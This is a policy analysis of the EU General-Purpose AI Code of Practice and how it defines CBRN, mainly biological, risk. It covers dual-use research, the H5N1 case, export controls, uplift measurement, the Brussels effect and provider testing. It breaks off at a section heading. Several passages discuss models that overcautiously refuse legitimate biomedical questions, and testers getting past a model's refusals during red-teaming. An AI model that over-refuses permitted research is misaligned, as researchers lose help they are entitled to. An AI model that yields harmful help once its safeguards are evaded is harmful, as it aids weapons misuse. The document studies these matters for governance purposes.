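# The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and the worldwide definition of biological hazard

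## What counts as hazardous biology, and how European rules spread

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025 to show developers how to comply with the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The Code covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into many products. Its safety and security chapter, one of three, applies only to the most capable models and lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm among four risks that their developers must always assess. Most of these developers are American or Chinese and serve users in many countries, so a European rule about what a model may explain about a virus could shape the answers that people outside the EU receive.

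The Code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act, which is binding law. Article 55 of the Act requires each provider (the company or body that develops a model and places it on the EU market) to evaluate its most capable models, assess and mitigate their systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm, specific to the most capable general-purpose models, that can spread through the products built on them. At present the class includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Act gives little detail on what assessing and mitigating involve in practice, as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) observed when the Code appeared. The Code provides a procedure for both.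 A provider that signs it (a signatory) can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, with less paperwork and more legal certainty. A provider that declines to sign must still comply with the Act and has to find another way to persuade the regulator, which is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

None of this settles what makes a piece of biology hazardous, a question that governments were arguing over long before language models existed.

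### Knowledge with two uses

Designing a vaccine or drug against a pathogen requires knowing how it infects, spreads and evades the immune system, and the same properties would interest someone planning an attack. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) describes dual-use research as work that scientists do for human benefit but that also carries security risks.

In the best-known case, from 2011, two research groups altered the H5N1 strain of avian influenza so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which laboratories commonly use as stand-ins for humans in influenza work. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not pass from person to person. The results were evidence about whether a human pandemic strain was possible, which health agencies badly wanted to know, but they also described how to make a lethal virus more contagious. The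 groups had submitted their manuscripts to *Science* and *Nature*, and the US government asked for advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel with no legal power to enforce its recommendations. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the panel recommended publication with certain details removed.

That advice depended on an editor being able to cut the harmful details and keep the useful ones. This is sometimes possible, but in the H5N1 papers at least some of the details that would help a malicious reader would also help a surveillance laboratory recognise a dangerous strain in the wild.

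### Drawing the line by purpose or by list

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits biological agents according to their purpose. In Article I, which the National Academies reproduce, each state promises never to make, obtain or keep biological agents or toxins in kinds and amounts with "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A second clause covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed for hostile use. The article names no organism, so a vaccine manufacturer and a weapons programme could keep the same bacterium and only the weapons programme would breach the treaty. It applies to agents "whatever their origin or method of production", including any synthesised for the first time in the future. According to the *Biological Weapons Convention* page of the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), 189 states have joined,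 so this is as close to a universal definition as the field has.

The Biological Weapons Convention's purpose test works tolerably for states because a state programme leaves evidence of its purpose, such as buildings, purchases and quantities out of proportion to any medical need. A question to a chatbot leaves much less evidence. A clinician and a poisoner can ask in identical words why a strain resists treatment, and either can lie about the reason for asking. Article I of the convention also applies to agents and equipment that states make or hold, so it doesn't cover a chatbot's explanation.

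Governments have written lists of hazardous materials so that customs officers have something to check at a border. The main lists come from the Australia Group, through which 42 countries and the EU align their export controls on materials that could be used in chemical or biological weapons. The 27 March version of the group's *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2026) has 57 entries for viruses, 22 for bacteria, 2 for fungi and 22 for toxins, along with controls on related genetic material. The EU carries these entries into its own law through Annex I of Regulation 2021/821, which governs exports of dual-use items. EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls* describes these as goods and technology that meet civilian needs but can also serve defence. The European Commission updates the annex regularly to keep it current. Its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)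 2025/2003* (2025) replaced the whole annex in November 2025, and AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a trade-compliance guide, reports a further replacement published on 19 November 2026.

Even a list of controlled agents involves judgement. The Australia Group controls botulinum toxin but exempts it in authorised medicines, and it exempts listed pathogens in the form of licensed vaccines. It keeps the tetanus bacterium on a separate warning list because the organism is everywhere in nature but past weapons programmes acquired it. Control of genes from listed bacteria and fungi depends on whether the gene is a significant hazard in itself or could "endow or enhance pathogenicity". A technical note defines that phrase as making an organism more usable for deliberately causing disease or death, which brings purpose into the test. A list is also limited to what people have thought to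 include, so a new agent that contains nothing taken from a listed one falls outside the pathogen list, however dangerous it is.

### What export control leaves free to explain

Export controls apply to knowledge as well as goods, and on a first reading they seem to apply to chatbots. The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) covers "technology" directly associated with listed pathogens, toxins and equipment, meaning specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a product. This information can take the form of "technical assistance", which includes written or spoken instruction, training, working knowledge and consulting. That definition reasonably describes what a language model provides when it coaches someone through a laboratory procedure.

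The exemptions remove much of this control. They cover anything already in the public domain, basic scientific research, and the minimum that an inventor must disclose to apply for a patent. The General Technology Note in Annex I repeats all three for EU law and also limits control to technology "required" for the listed goods.

The public-domain exemption covers anything available without restrictions on its further dissemination. Language models learn largely from published text, so most individual facts in an answer will be exempt. But a model also selects and orders those facts, adapts them to the user's particular problem, and troubleshoots when something goes wrong. Neither the Australia Group's definitions nor the General Technology Note resolves whether a tailored answer made of exempt pieces is itself exempt. More basically, the Australia Group defines an export as a shipment or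 transmission out of the country, so when the user and the server are in the same country there is no export to license.

Basic scientific research, for these purposes, is work done mainly to acquire new knowledge of fundamental principles and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim". Someone has to judge a project's primary aim, and that can go badly, as it did in the H5N1 affair. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands led one of the two ferret studies, and the Dutch government told him he needed an export licence to publish. According to a presentation on the website of UNODA (2021), the American debate had caught the government by surprise and a licence seemed the only instrument available. Fouchier refused at first. He called the work basic research and also said it had practical benefits for surveillance, vaccines and antiviral drugs, as CIDRAP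 News reported in *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. A Dutch official replied that the exemption did not apply.

Fouchier then applied under protest, facing up to six years in prison if he did not, and received the licence in April 2012. His employer sued over the principle. In September 2013 a district court sided with the government, holding that judges should read exemptions strictly and that scientists have no right to decide whether their own work is basic research (CIDRAP News, *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*). An appeal court annulled the ruling in mid-2015 because Fouchier had already applied for and obtained the licence, so the lower court should never have taken the case (Arms Control Law, *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*, 2015). Four years of dispute left no standing judgment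 on where basic research ends. Publication made the licence question moot for everyone else, because the public-domain exemption applies to a paper once it is freely available, and an AI developer can train on it like any other text.

### Uplift

AI evaluators use a different measure, uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with a model than with other available resources. If 10 of 100 novices complete a laboratory exercise with the internet alone, and 15 of 100 complete it when they also have a model, the uplift is 5 percentage points. CSET lists human uplift studies, benchmarks and adversarial testing among the evaluations providers can use to analyse risk under the Code.

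Measuring uplift avoids both problems that make the older criteria unworkable. Evaluators don't have to check whether each fact was already published, because the comparison group can use published sources too. They also don't have to judge a particular user's intent, because the study measures how much a model helps a group of people.

"Uplift" has serious difficulties of its own, though, so it is better thought of as a family of measurements than as a definition. The result depends heavily on who takes part. An explanation that helps a beginner a great deal may be worth nothing to a virologist, and a tool that speeds up the virologist's work may be useless to the beginner. The baseline matters at least as much. If "other available resources" means a search engine, a capable model may show a large effect. If it includes rival models of equal ability, the same model will show almost none,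 even though people with access to any of them can now do far more than they could before such models existed. Researchers also cannot ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they have to use harmless substitute tasks and infer from the results how much a model would help with a real one.

Measurement alone cannot determine whether five percentage points is too much. Someone has to choose the threshold, and CSET notes that the Code lets providers choose the level of risk they will accept, provided they fix it in advance. Providers must still decide which answers to withhold and from whom, and it is hard to make those decisions without referring to specific pathogens and users' purposes.

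### The Brussels effect

The EU has mostly followed an international standard in controlling biological goods. Annex I implements lists that the Australia Group agreed on, and other governments have adopted those lists by agreement or copied them. The Australia Group (2026), in its chair's statement of 12 June, noted that many countries outside the Group use the lists, while each participant makes its own licensing decisions. If the Code's treatment of biology spreads, it may do so by a different route that needs no agreement between governments.

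Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named that route in her 2012 article *The Brussels Effect* and expanded the theory into a 2020 book of the same name. She argues that market forces alone can turn EU rules into global ones. The EU regulates only its own market, but companies that want to sell there must comply, and some then find it cheaper or simpler to follow the same rules everywhere. Bradford calls this the de facto Brussels effect. The de jure effect occurs when other governments write similar rules into their own law.

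*Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014), a shorter version of the article, sets out five conditions and uses the EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, as an example. REACH dates from 2006 and requires companies to register chemicals with safety data before selling them in the EU. It is worth checking against all five conditions because each has a different role.

Market size comes first. Its influence on a company depends on how much the company sells in the EU relative to what it could sell elsewhere, weighed against the cost of adjusting to EU rules. When Bradford wrote, the EU had 500 million consumers and an economy of about $17 trillion, and few large chemical producers could have replaced those sales. EU rules on recyclable and toxic components in cars changed what Japanese and Korean manufacturers built, but barely affected American carmakers, which sold almost no cars in Europe.

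A large market has no such influence without regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write and enforce rules and the authority to shut out firms that break them. For REACH, the EU had a dedicated chemicals agency. The Environmental Defense Fund's *One solid step for REACH, one giant leap for chemicals policy* (2011) counted 4,725 substances in 26,185 registrations by the first major deadline, in November 2010. These figures don't measure how well the agency checked the data, but they indicate that companies took the obligation seriously.

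The rules must also be strict, since a product that meets the strictest standard will usually meet weaker ones. REACH put the burden of proof on industry. The World's *reaching regs* (2013), an American public-radio item, said it forced the makers of more than 30,000 chemicals, including American companies, to prove their products safe. Bradford notes that regulators in the United States, by contrast, had to quantify a risk and find it unreasonable before they could intervene.

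Bradford's fourth condition is that the target of regulation is "inelastic", meaning that it cannot move away. A chemical company can move a factory from Germany to Texas, but its European customers remain in Europe and REACH still applies to what they buy. Capital can leave, so a heavy EU tax on financial transactions could push trading to other financial centres.

These four conditions give the EU power over anything sold in Europe, wherever it was made. A standard becomes global only if the product or conduct is also non-divisible, meaning that a company cannot, or cannot cheaply, offer one version in the EU and another elsewhere. Dow Chemical announced that all its production would comply with REACH, wherever it was sold. Revlon, Unilever and L'Oréal reformulated all their products to fit the regulation, and Estée Lauder applied a single safety standard to 95% of its output. Some of this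 evidence comes from companies describing their own compliance, and Estée Lauder's uniformity was only partial, but it still shows large firms choosing to make one version of a product rather than two.

Under REACH, the obstacle to dividing production was economic, because separate product lines cost more. Bradford also describes legal and technical obstacles. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the deal ended worldwide, even though American authorities had cleared it, because two companies cannot merge in one jurisdiction and stay separate in another. Bradford says Google changed its data practices globally because it had trouble isolating European data. With DVDs, however, region codes let distributors sell different versions in different places at little cost, and no global standard followed. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised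 world*, an interview about the book, says that non-divisibility explains the most in the theory, and adds that some firms that could divide their products choose not to for the sake of their brand. It is also the condition that engineering can most easily change, since a company that finds uniform compliance expensive has a reason to invent a way to separate its markets. The conduct of providers since August 2025 can help show whether AI models are more like cosmetics or DVDs in this respect.

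In Bradford's original account, the de jure effect often follows from the de facto one, because exporters that have already paid to meet EU rules lobby their own governments to impose the same costs on domestic competitors. By 2021 she gave more weight to other channels, such as the appeal of detailed EU legislation as a template for governments with fewer resources. In chemicals, the US Congress passed a stricter and broader reform of its statute in 2016, though domestic pressures make it hard to say how much REACH contributed.

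*Brussels effect or experimentalism* (Crum, 2025) questions whether the AI Act will spread as Bradford's theory predicts. It contrasts that theory with "experimentalist governance", an idea from Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin in which many jurisdictions face the same uncertain problem, try their own remedies, watch one another and copy selectively. Crum treats the two as points on a spectrum and places the AI Act nearer the experimentalist end, because the Act is largely procedural and leaves much open. Companies around the world could therefore write risk assessments in the European manner and still differ on which biology questions their models may answer.

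To say that the Code defines hazardous biology for the world is therefore to make three claims, each of which could be true or false independently of the others. The first is that the Code contains a definition firm enough that two providers applying it to the same model would reach roughly the same answer. The second is that this definition reaches users outside Europe, through company practice or the laws of other states. The third is that it should. Bradford does not address the third claim, because her article is descriptive and she expressly declines to discuss whether strict standards are efficient or desirable. A rule that spreads because markets reward uniformity can still be too strict for a researcher in one country or too loose to keep another country safe.

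## 2023 to July 2025: how help with weapons became the test in the Code

The Code's test for biological risk began with voluntary commitments that seven American AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made to the White House in July 2023. The companies agreed to test new models before release and to pay particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, "such as the ways in which systems can lower barriers to entry" for developing, designing, acquiring or using weapons. In October 2023 the G7 governments repeated the phrase with small changes in the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, another voluntary text for AI developers. By the time EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act that December, the phrase was a standard way of describing these risks.

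Companies that were already testing in 2023 whether their models could help with biological weapons did not start because of the Code, which appeared in 2025. The Code may have changed how they test or made it harder for them to stop.

### The first company thresholds

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic gave a first answer to the question of how much risk is too much. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on laboratory biosafety levels. A level 2 model might produce instructions for making a biological weapon, but they would be too unreliable to use or no better than what a search engine finds. A model reached level 3 if access to it would "substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse" beyond what people could do without it. Anthropic promised stricter safeguards and security for models at that level.

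OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December 2023, in a beta version with four risk levels from low to critical. A model reached the high level for CBRN if it gave "meaningfully improved assistance" that would enable anyone with basic training in a relevant field, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, to create a CBRN threat. It also did so if it enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 had separate thresholds for these two cases. One applied to a model capable of "significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats", and the other to a model that could significantly enable someone with at least a doctorate to develop novel ones.

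All three companies described uplift with an adverb ("substantially", "meaningfully", "significantly") and gave no number. Anthropic named the baseline, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind were more exact about the person receiving help. These choices affect how a model is rated. A model that helped a trained virologist to reproduce a known threat would have reached OpenAI's medium level, one below high, but neither of Google DeepMind's biological thresholds, because the threshold for experts covered only novel threats.

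### The wording in the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. According to Brundage and Ball's *On the EU AI Code of Practice* (2024), legislators had already negotiated much of the law when general-purpose models arrived, so they added a placeholder and left the details for later. The operative articles therefore do not define biological risk. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. That impact can come from a model's reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

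Biology appears in recital 110. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, and they guide its interpretation without creating duties of their own. This one cites "international approaches" for the need to pay attention to several dangers, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, "such as the ways in which barriers to entry can be lowered" for weapons. The recital borrows its wording from the G7's Hiroshima code, down to the missing comma between "design" and "acquisition" in the list of what a weapon-maker does. It leaves out the G7's mention of non-state actors, which was the only indication in that sentence of who might benefit from the help.

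Article 56(1) then gave the Code's drafters a legal reason to keep borrowing, because it provides for codes of practice "taking into account international approaches". Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, highlights this phrase in *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. She describes the Act itself as inspired by the Hiroshima code.

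### Four versions of one sentence

The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the three working groups on systemic risk. Around 1,000 people attended the first plenary in September 2024. Model providers made up 4% of them, according to CSIS, but they also had separate workshops with the AI Office. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports 427 submissions to the opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

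The first draft, which the European Commission published on 14 November 2024, listed six systemic risks. Its CBRN item covered "dual-use science risks" that enable weapons attacks through development, design, acquisition and use, among other things. The item had no threshold, so read literally, it could have covered much ordinary microbiology. The chairs knew that much was missing, and they asked participants what makes a risk systemic, what the tiers of severity should be, and whether there was "already a nascent standard or a consensus forming" on those tiers.

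Five weeks later, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) replaced "dual-use science" with the idea of barriers to entry and added the word "significantly". It also noted that the item was without prejudice to legitimate scientific research and beneficial applications. For the first time, the chairs published their considerations for choosing the risks. Some came from the Act's definition and some from the nature of the harm, such as its speed or irreversibility. Others were practical. The risk should be sufficiently recognized in international frameworks, with the Hiroshima code as the first example. Providers should be able to assess it, and existing work by providers, scientists or others should already have shown that this was possible for at least some aspects of it.

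These practical considerations are the best evidence of who borrowed from whom. They favoured risks that companies had already begun to measure, and CBRN was one of the main ones. They don't establish that the chairs took any particular phrase from a company's framework. Google DeepMind had used "significantly" seven months earlier, but the word is common in regulation and the chairs could easily have chosen it independently.

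The third draft came out on 11 March 2025, about three weeks late, as Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reported. The chairs extended the item from attacks to "attacks or accidents" and added a second way for a model to be dangerous, by increasing the potential impact of a weapon. They removed the note protecting research, and they also removed the practical considerations, which they now thought too likely to change and too dependent on each company's circumstances. The final text of 10 July extended the item again.

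| Version | Harm | What the model does | Stages | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Attacks | Enables them, with no degree given | Development, design, acquisition, use | Weapons |
| December 2024 | Attacks | Significantly lowers barriers for malicious actors | The same four | Weapons |
| March 2025 | Attacks or accidents | Significantly lowers barriers, or increases potential impact | The same four | Weapons |
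| July 2025 | Attacks or accidents | Significantly lowers barriers, or significantly increases potential impact | Design, development, acquisition, release, distribution, use | Weapons or materials |

The chairs cut the list of compulsory risks from six to five in December and to four in March, merging automated AI research into loss of control and removing large-scale discrimination. CBRN was second on the list in all three drafts, after cyber offence, and moved to first in July.

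*Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a brief for the European Policy Centre in Brussels, concludes that the drafters made significant concessions under pressure from industry and the US government, particularly in the last few months. But the biological item mostly became broader in that period, covering more kinds of harm, more stages and more objects, although the second "significantly" in the final text made one branch of the test harder to meet. If companies lobbied to weaken this item, they had little success.

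### Who objected, and to what

Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, disputed the biological item on the list. In *EU AI Act* (2024), a summary of its comments on the first draft, it called CBRN "a remote concern" and complained that three of the six listed risks depended on imagined malicious users. It wanted more attention to harms from careless deployment at scale, such as failures in critical software written by AI. Large developers had already published safety frameworks on the same topics, so Hugging Face argued that the drafters were choosing risks those developers would readily accept and putting smaller developers at a disadvantage.

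The complaint about origins was well founded, as the second draft's selection criteria confirmed a week later. The argument that CBRN did not belong on the list was weaker. Hugging Face cited recital 110 for its references to major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors, but it also names CBRN risks. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so an unlikely event can qualify if it would be severe enough. The evidence was also changing. In May 2025, two months before the final text, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its level 3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help with CBRN weapons.

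In November 2024, Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, and Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, also commented in favor of a shorter list, but one that kept CBRN. They argued that a systemic risk should be something a developer can measure before release. They noted that all major Western developers were already testing for CBRN under commitments they had made to the White House and at the Bletchley and Seoul summits, but could not see how a company would begin to measure effects on "human agency". They also proposed assessing a model's marginal risk, using the risk already posed by currently available models as the baseline. This would have filled a gap, though it had the weakness of any baseline that includes rival models, and the final clause did not adopt it.

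By March 2025, the debate had shifted to risks that the draft Code no longer required providers to assess. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, pointed out that recital 110 also mentions bias and threats to privacy, which the compulsory list now omitted. Later that month, CDT's European office joined the Ada Lovelace Institute, Article 19 and others in a letter to the Commission, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). The signatories objected that discrimination, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images were now listed only for "potential consideration", so providers could decline to select them. They did not ask the Commission to remove or weaken the CBRN item.

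Their letter does, however, support part of Hugging Face's account. It quotes the explanation that the chairs wanted to make compliance easy by using a kind of safety framework that "many companies are already using", and lists the frameworks they had cited from nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. The signatories replied that all but one of these frameworks were never meant to deal meaningfully with human rights or child abuse material. Critics with quite different priorities had therefore noticed that the Code's compulsory risks were largely the ones leading companies had already chosen to manage.

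The final text gave the civil society groups part of what they wanted. Providers must now consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks, but they must still decide for themselves whether any such risk is systemic. The Code itself classes the four specified risks as systemic, so a provider can't leave biology out of its assessment by concluding that the danger is remote. Torchio and Goodger therefore overstate the change when they welcome the text as no longer distinguishing between systemic risks.

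### The final clause, phrase by phrase

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, contains the clause in point 1 of Appendix 1.4. The final wording has two sentences, one naming the risk and the other giving examples of what it includes.

The clause covers the risk of a model "enabling" CBRN "attacks or accidents". A model can enable harm simply by helping someone else cause it. The word "accidents" takes the clause beyond the purpose test of the Biological Weapons Convention. If a model's advice made a well-meaning researcher more likely to let a dangerous culture escape, the model would fall within the clause even though the researcher had no hostile purpose. However, the examples in the second sentence, such as lowering barriers "for malicious actors", fit accidents badly. A provider therefore has to assess the risk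 of accidents without any indication of how much added risk would count.

"Significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" is the phrase with the longest history, and it mainly concerns people who could not otherwise make a weapon. The clause does not specify which barriers it means. They might be knowledge, laboratory skill, equipment, money or time, and a model can lower one without lowering the others. Someone with perfect written instructions may still fail in the laboratory. Whether the model has significantly lowered the barriers for that person depends on whether the evaluator measures what people know or what they can produce.

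The phrase "significantly increasing the potential impact achieved" is more relevant to people who have already overcome the barriers. An expert might use a capable model to make a biological agent more harmful. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both addressed experts separately in their thresholds, and the Code did the same from the third draft onwards. A model can meet one part of the wording without meeting the other, so a provider that tests only whether the model helps beginners has not assessed the part about impact.

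The stages are design, development, acquisition, release, distribution and use. Because the list is joined by "and", it could be read to mean that a model must help at every stage. That reading is hard to defend under Recital (i), in which signatories agree to interpret the whole chapter in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. An attacker might need significant help with only one difficult stage.

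Finally, the help must concern "related weapons or materials", whereas the drafts had covered only weapons. Adding "materials" extends the clause to pathogens and toxins that nobody has yet made into weapons. This matters a good deal in biology because the organism is often the hardest thing to obtain, and a hospital's sample may look the same as an attacker's. The addition also brings the clause closer to what export controls cover. However, the clause does not cite the Australia Group's lists or Annex I of the EU's own dual-use regulation, which the drafters could easily have done.

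### What the clause leaves out

The clause names no specific agents, and this is its easiest omission to defend. A list would have missed novel organisms, as the export-control lists do. It might also have encouraged providers to block the names of pathogens, which would inconvenience clinicians and do little to stop anyone who could describe an organism without naming it. But the clause does not treat biology separately even in general terms, and covers four kinds of weapon in one sentence although the obstacles to making them are very different. The main obstacle to a nuclear weapon is fissile material, which no chatbot can supply. Knowledge and technique are a larger part of the obstacle to a biological weapon, so an equally good explanation could be far more dangerous in biology.

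The Code also does not describe a reference actor, the person whose ability the provider should measure. "Malicious actors" could be a lone teenager, a terrorist group with a trained chemist or a government. The glossary of the same chapter is more precise about non-state attackers who might try to steal a model, describing them as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Samwald and colleagues give no similar description for biology. Each provider writes its own scenarios of how harm might occur, and its tests have to match the abilities of the misusers in those scenarios.

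"Significantly" has no stated measure or baseline. The Act helps a little, because recital (i) refers doubtful cases to the definition of systemic risk. That definition covers only risks specific to the most advanced models, which excludes any risk that a textbook or an old chatbot poses equally well. This gives a kind of baseline, but it moves, because a provider could argue that a risk no longer qualifies once less advanced models pose it too.

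The clause does not forbid any category of knowledge. It does not require a model to refuse to explain how a virus evades immunity or how a laboratory grows a particular bacterium. Such answers matter only if they contribute to an attack or accident, and a provider could satisfy the Code by withholding them, by restricting them to vetted researchers, or by showing that they make no significant difference.

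### Preserving medicine and acting on thin evidence

The clause itself has no exemption for research, so legitimate biology now depends largely on recital (f) for protection. The recital encourages providers to develop methods that address a risk while keeping useful capabilities, and its one example is "mitigating biosecurity risks without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". It also acknowledges that these methods take more technical effort than cruder ones.

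Recital (f) is weaker than the note in the second draft. The note qualified the risk itself, so a provider or researcher could have cited it to argue that legitimate science fell outside the item. The recital concerns only the choice of safeguards. It treats precision as an advance in the state of the art that providers ought to pursue, and the word "unduly" implies that some loss to medicine may be acceptable. It gives vaccine researchers no right to an answer when a model refuses their questions. Earlier drafts also contained a reminder that many of the listed capabilities have beneficial uses and do not by themselves show that a model is dangerous. The final appendix and its recitals omit it. These deletions matter more to anyone worried about overcautious models than anything critics argued about in 2024 and 2025.

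Recital (g) favours caution. It invokes the precautionary principle, which the third draft traced to Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the basis of EU environmental policy. According to the recital, the principle is particularly important where data are too scarce or too poor for a complete assessment. Signatories also agree that they should consider current trends in adoption and research when identifying risks. Evidence on biological uplift is often too poor for a complete assessment because nobody can run the decisive experiment.

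The two recitals are compatible in principle, since one is about recognising risks and the other about designing safeguards. A provider could take the danger seriously on incomplete evidence and still restrict as little biology as possible. In practice, a provider that is uncertain about the danger is also uncertain about which answers create it, and will find it hard to restrict only those. The Code does not rank the recitals, so the balance between them will depend on the provider and on what the AI Office will accept.

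### A definition or an instruction to define

The clause in effect instructs signatories to define hazardous biology themselves. Suppose two signatories test the same model. One gives it to science undergraduates, compares them with a group using a search engine, and finds a large improvement. The other gives it to experienced virologists, compares them with colleagues using last year's models, and finds almost no improvement. They would reach opposite conclusions about whether the model significantly helps with biological weapons, and both could defend their method from the wording of Appendix 1.4. Other requirements in the Code might expose a badly designed study, but both of these studies could be well designed.

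The second draft had a firmer rule, under which providers were to define their risk tiers, where possible, on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". The chairs removed the rule in March 2025, explaining in the European Commission's third draft that it contradicted the flexibility the same measure gave providers to define tiers in different ways. That was reasonable, but they could also have resolved the inconsistency by reducing the flexibility. Their choice left each company to set the level of danger in its own framework.

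The instruction still requires every signatory to consider beginners and experts, accidents and attacks, and materials as well as finished weapons. None of the first three company frameworks covered all of these so explicitly. The instruction also requires providers to assess how much the model changes what someone can do, regardless of which organism is involved.

Statutes often use words like "significant" or "reasonable" and leave regulators and courts to give them meaning case by case. The AI Office could do this through guidance, since signatories have agreed to read the chapter in light of it. The chairs write, in a statement accompanying the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, that they drafted for only about 5 to 15 providers and that the chapter can be "a starting point for global standards". With so few companies, the AI Office could examine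 each one's biological threshold and push them towards a common level. In July 2025 it had not yet done so for any of them, and the only worked-out thresholds for "significantly" were the ones the companies had written for themselves.

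## July 2025: how a provider turns the wording into thresholds and safeguards

A provider that signs the Code has to turn one clause about CBRN attacks and accidents into a decision about a particular model. It writes scenarios of how harm could happen, gathers evidence, and compares it with a risk tier, a measurable level of capability that the provider defines itself. It then decides whether to release the model and explains the decision to the AI Office. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a commentary published two days after the final text, credits the Code with turning the Act's high-level requirements into concrete standards. The steps and the paperwork are concrete, but the provider keeps a good deal of freedom, more at some steps than at others.

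### Scenarios

Since Measure 2.1 makes CBRN compulsory, every signatory must write scenarios for it. Measure 2.2 requires these to be "appropriate" and leaves their number and detail to the provider. The provider therefore decides who the attacker is, what the attacker already knows, and at what point the model helps.

That choice affects how rigorously the provider must later test the model, because the tests have to match the misusers' abilities. Fairly ordinary prompts may be enough if the scenario features one undergraduate with a chat window, but for a funded team, testers may have to retrain the model or connect it to specialised software. Appendix 3.2 also requires state-of-the-art methods in every case, which limits the benefit of choosing an easy scenario, but a narrow scenario can still produce a reassuring result even when the provider follows the rules.

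In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind says it built its CBRN scenarios from public literature, case studies, expert surveys and internal judgement. It calls its estimates of the resulting harm highly uncertain because historical and empirical data are lacking, and considers them useful mainly for ranking scenarios and indicating rough magnitudes.

The Code sets no death toll at which harm becomes large enough to count. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary of how it meets the Code, defines systemic risk to include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. These figures match those in California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which OpenAI also wrote the document to satisfy.

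### Evidence

Under Measure 3.1, the provider gathers information that does not depend on its own model, such as published research, expert interviews, incident records and the capabilities of rival models. Under Measure 3.2, it tests the model itself. The Code's examples include question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming (in which testers try to get harmful help out of the model), human uplift studies, and stand-ins for classified material. Because these are only examples, a signatory can leave out uplift studies if its other methods are good enough, but it must include open-ended testing to find abilities that nobody anticipated.

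The tests must be "at least state-of-the-art". In the glossary, Samwald and colleagues define the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. They define best practice as what the providers of these models accept as working best. A company therefore can't defend weak tests by pointing to its own habits. But few companies provide these models, and the leading ones largely set the standard by which the AI Office will judge them. CSET describes the chapter as a minimum standard of practice, and in biology that minimum will rise only as fast as the tests improve.

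Appendix 3 is more exact about how to run the tests. Results must be valid within the test, informative about the world outside it, and reproducible. Testers need relevant expertise, such as a doctorate or three years of work in the field. They also need enough time, and the Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods. Finally, they need the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, if one exists. Otherwise they could mistake a refusal for a lack of knowledge, and would learn little about what an attacker could obtain by getting past it.

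The provider then models how its AI could lead to the harm (Measure 3.3) and estimates the harm's probability and severity (Measure 3.4). The Code accepts almost any format for these estimates, including a probability distribution, a range of percentages and euros, or a single word such as "moderate". Two providers could therefore both comply with estimates that the AI Office cannot compare.

### What beginners achieved in a laboratory

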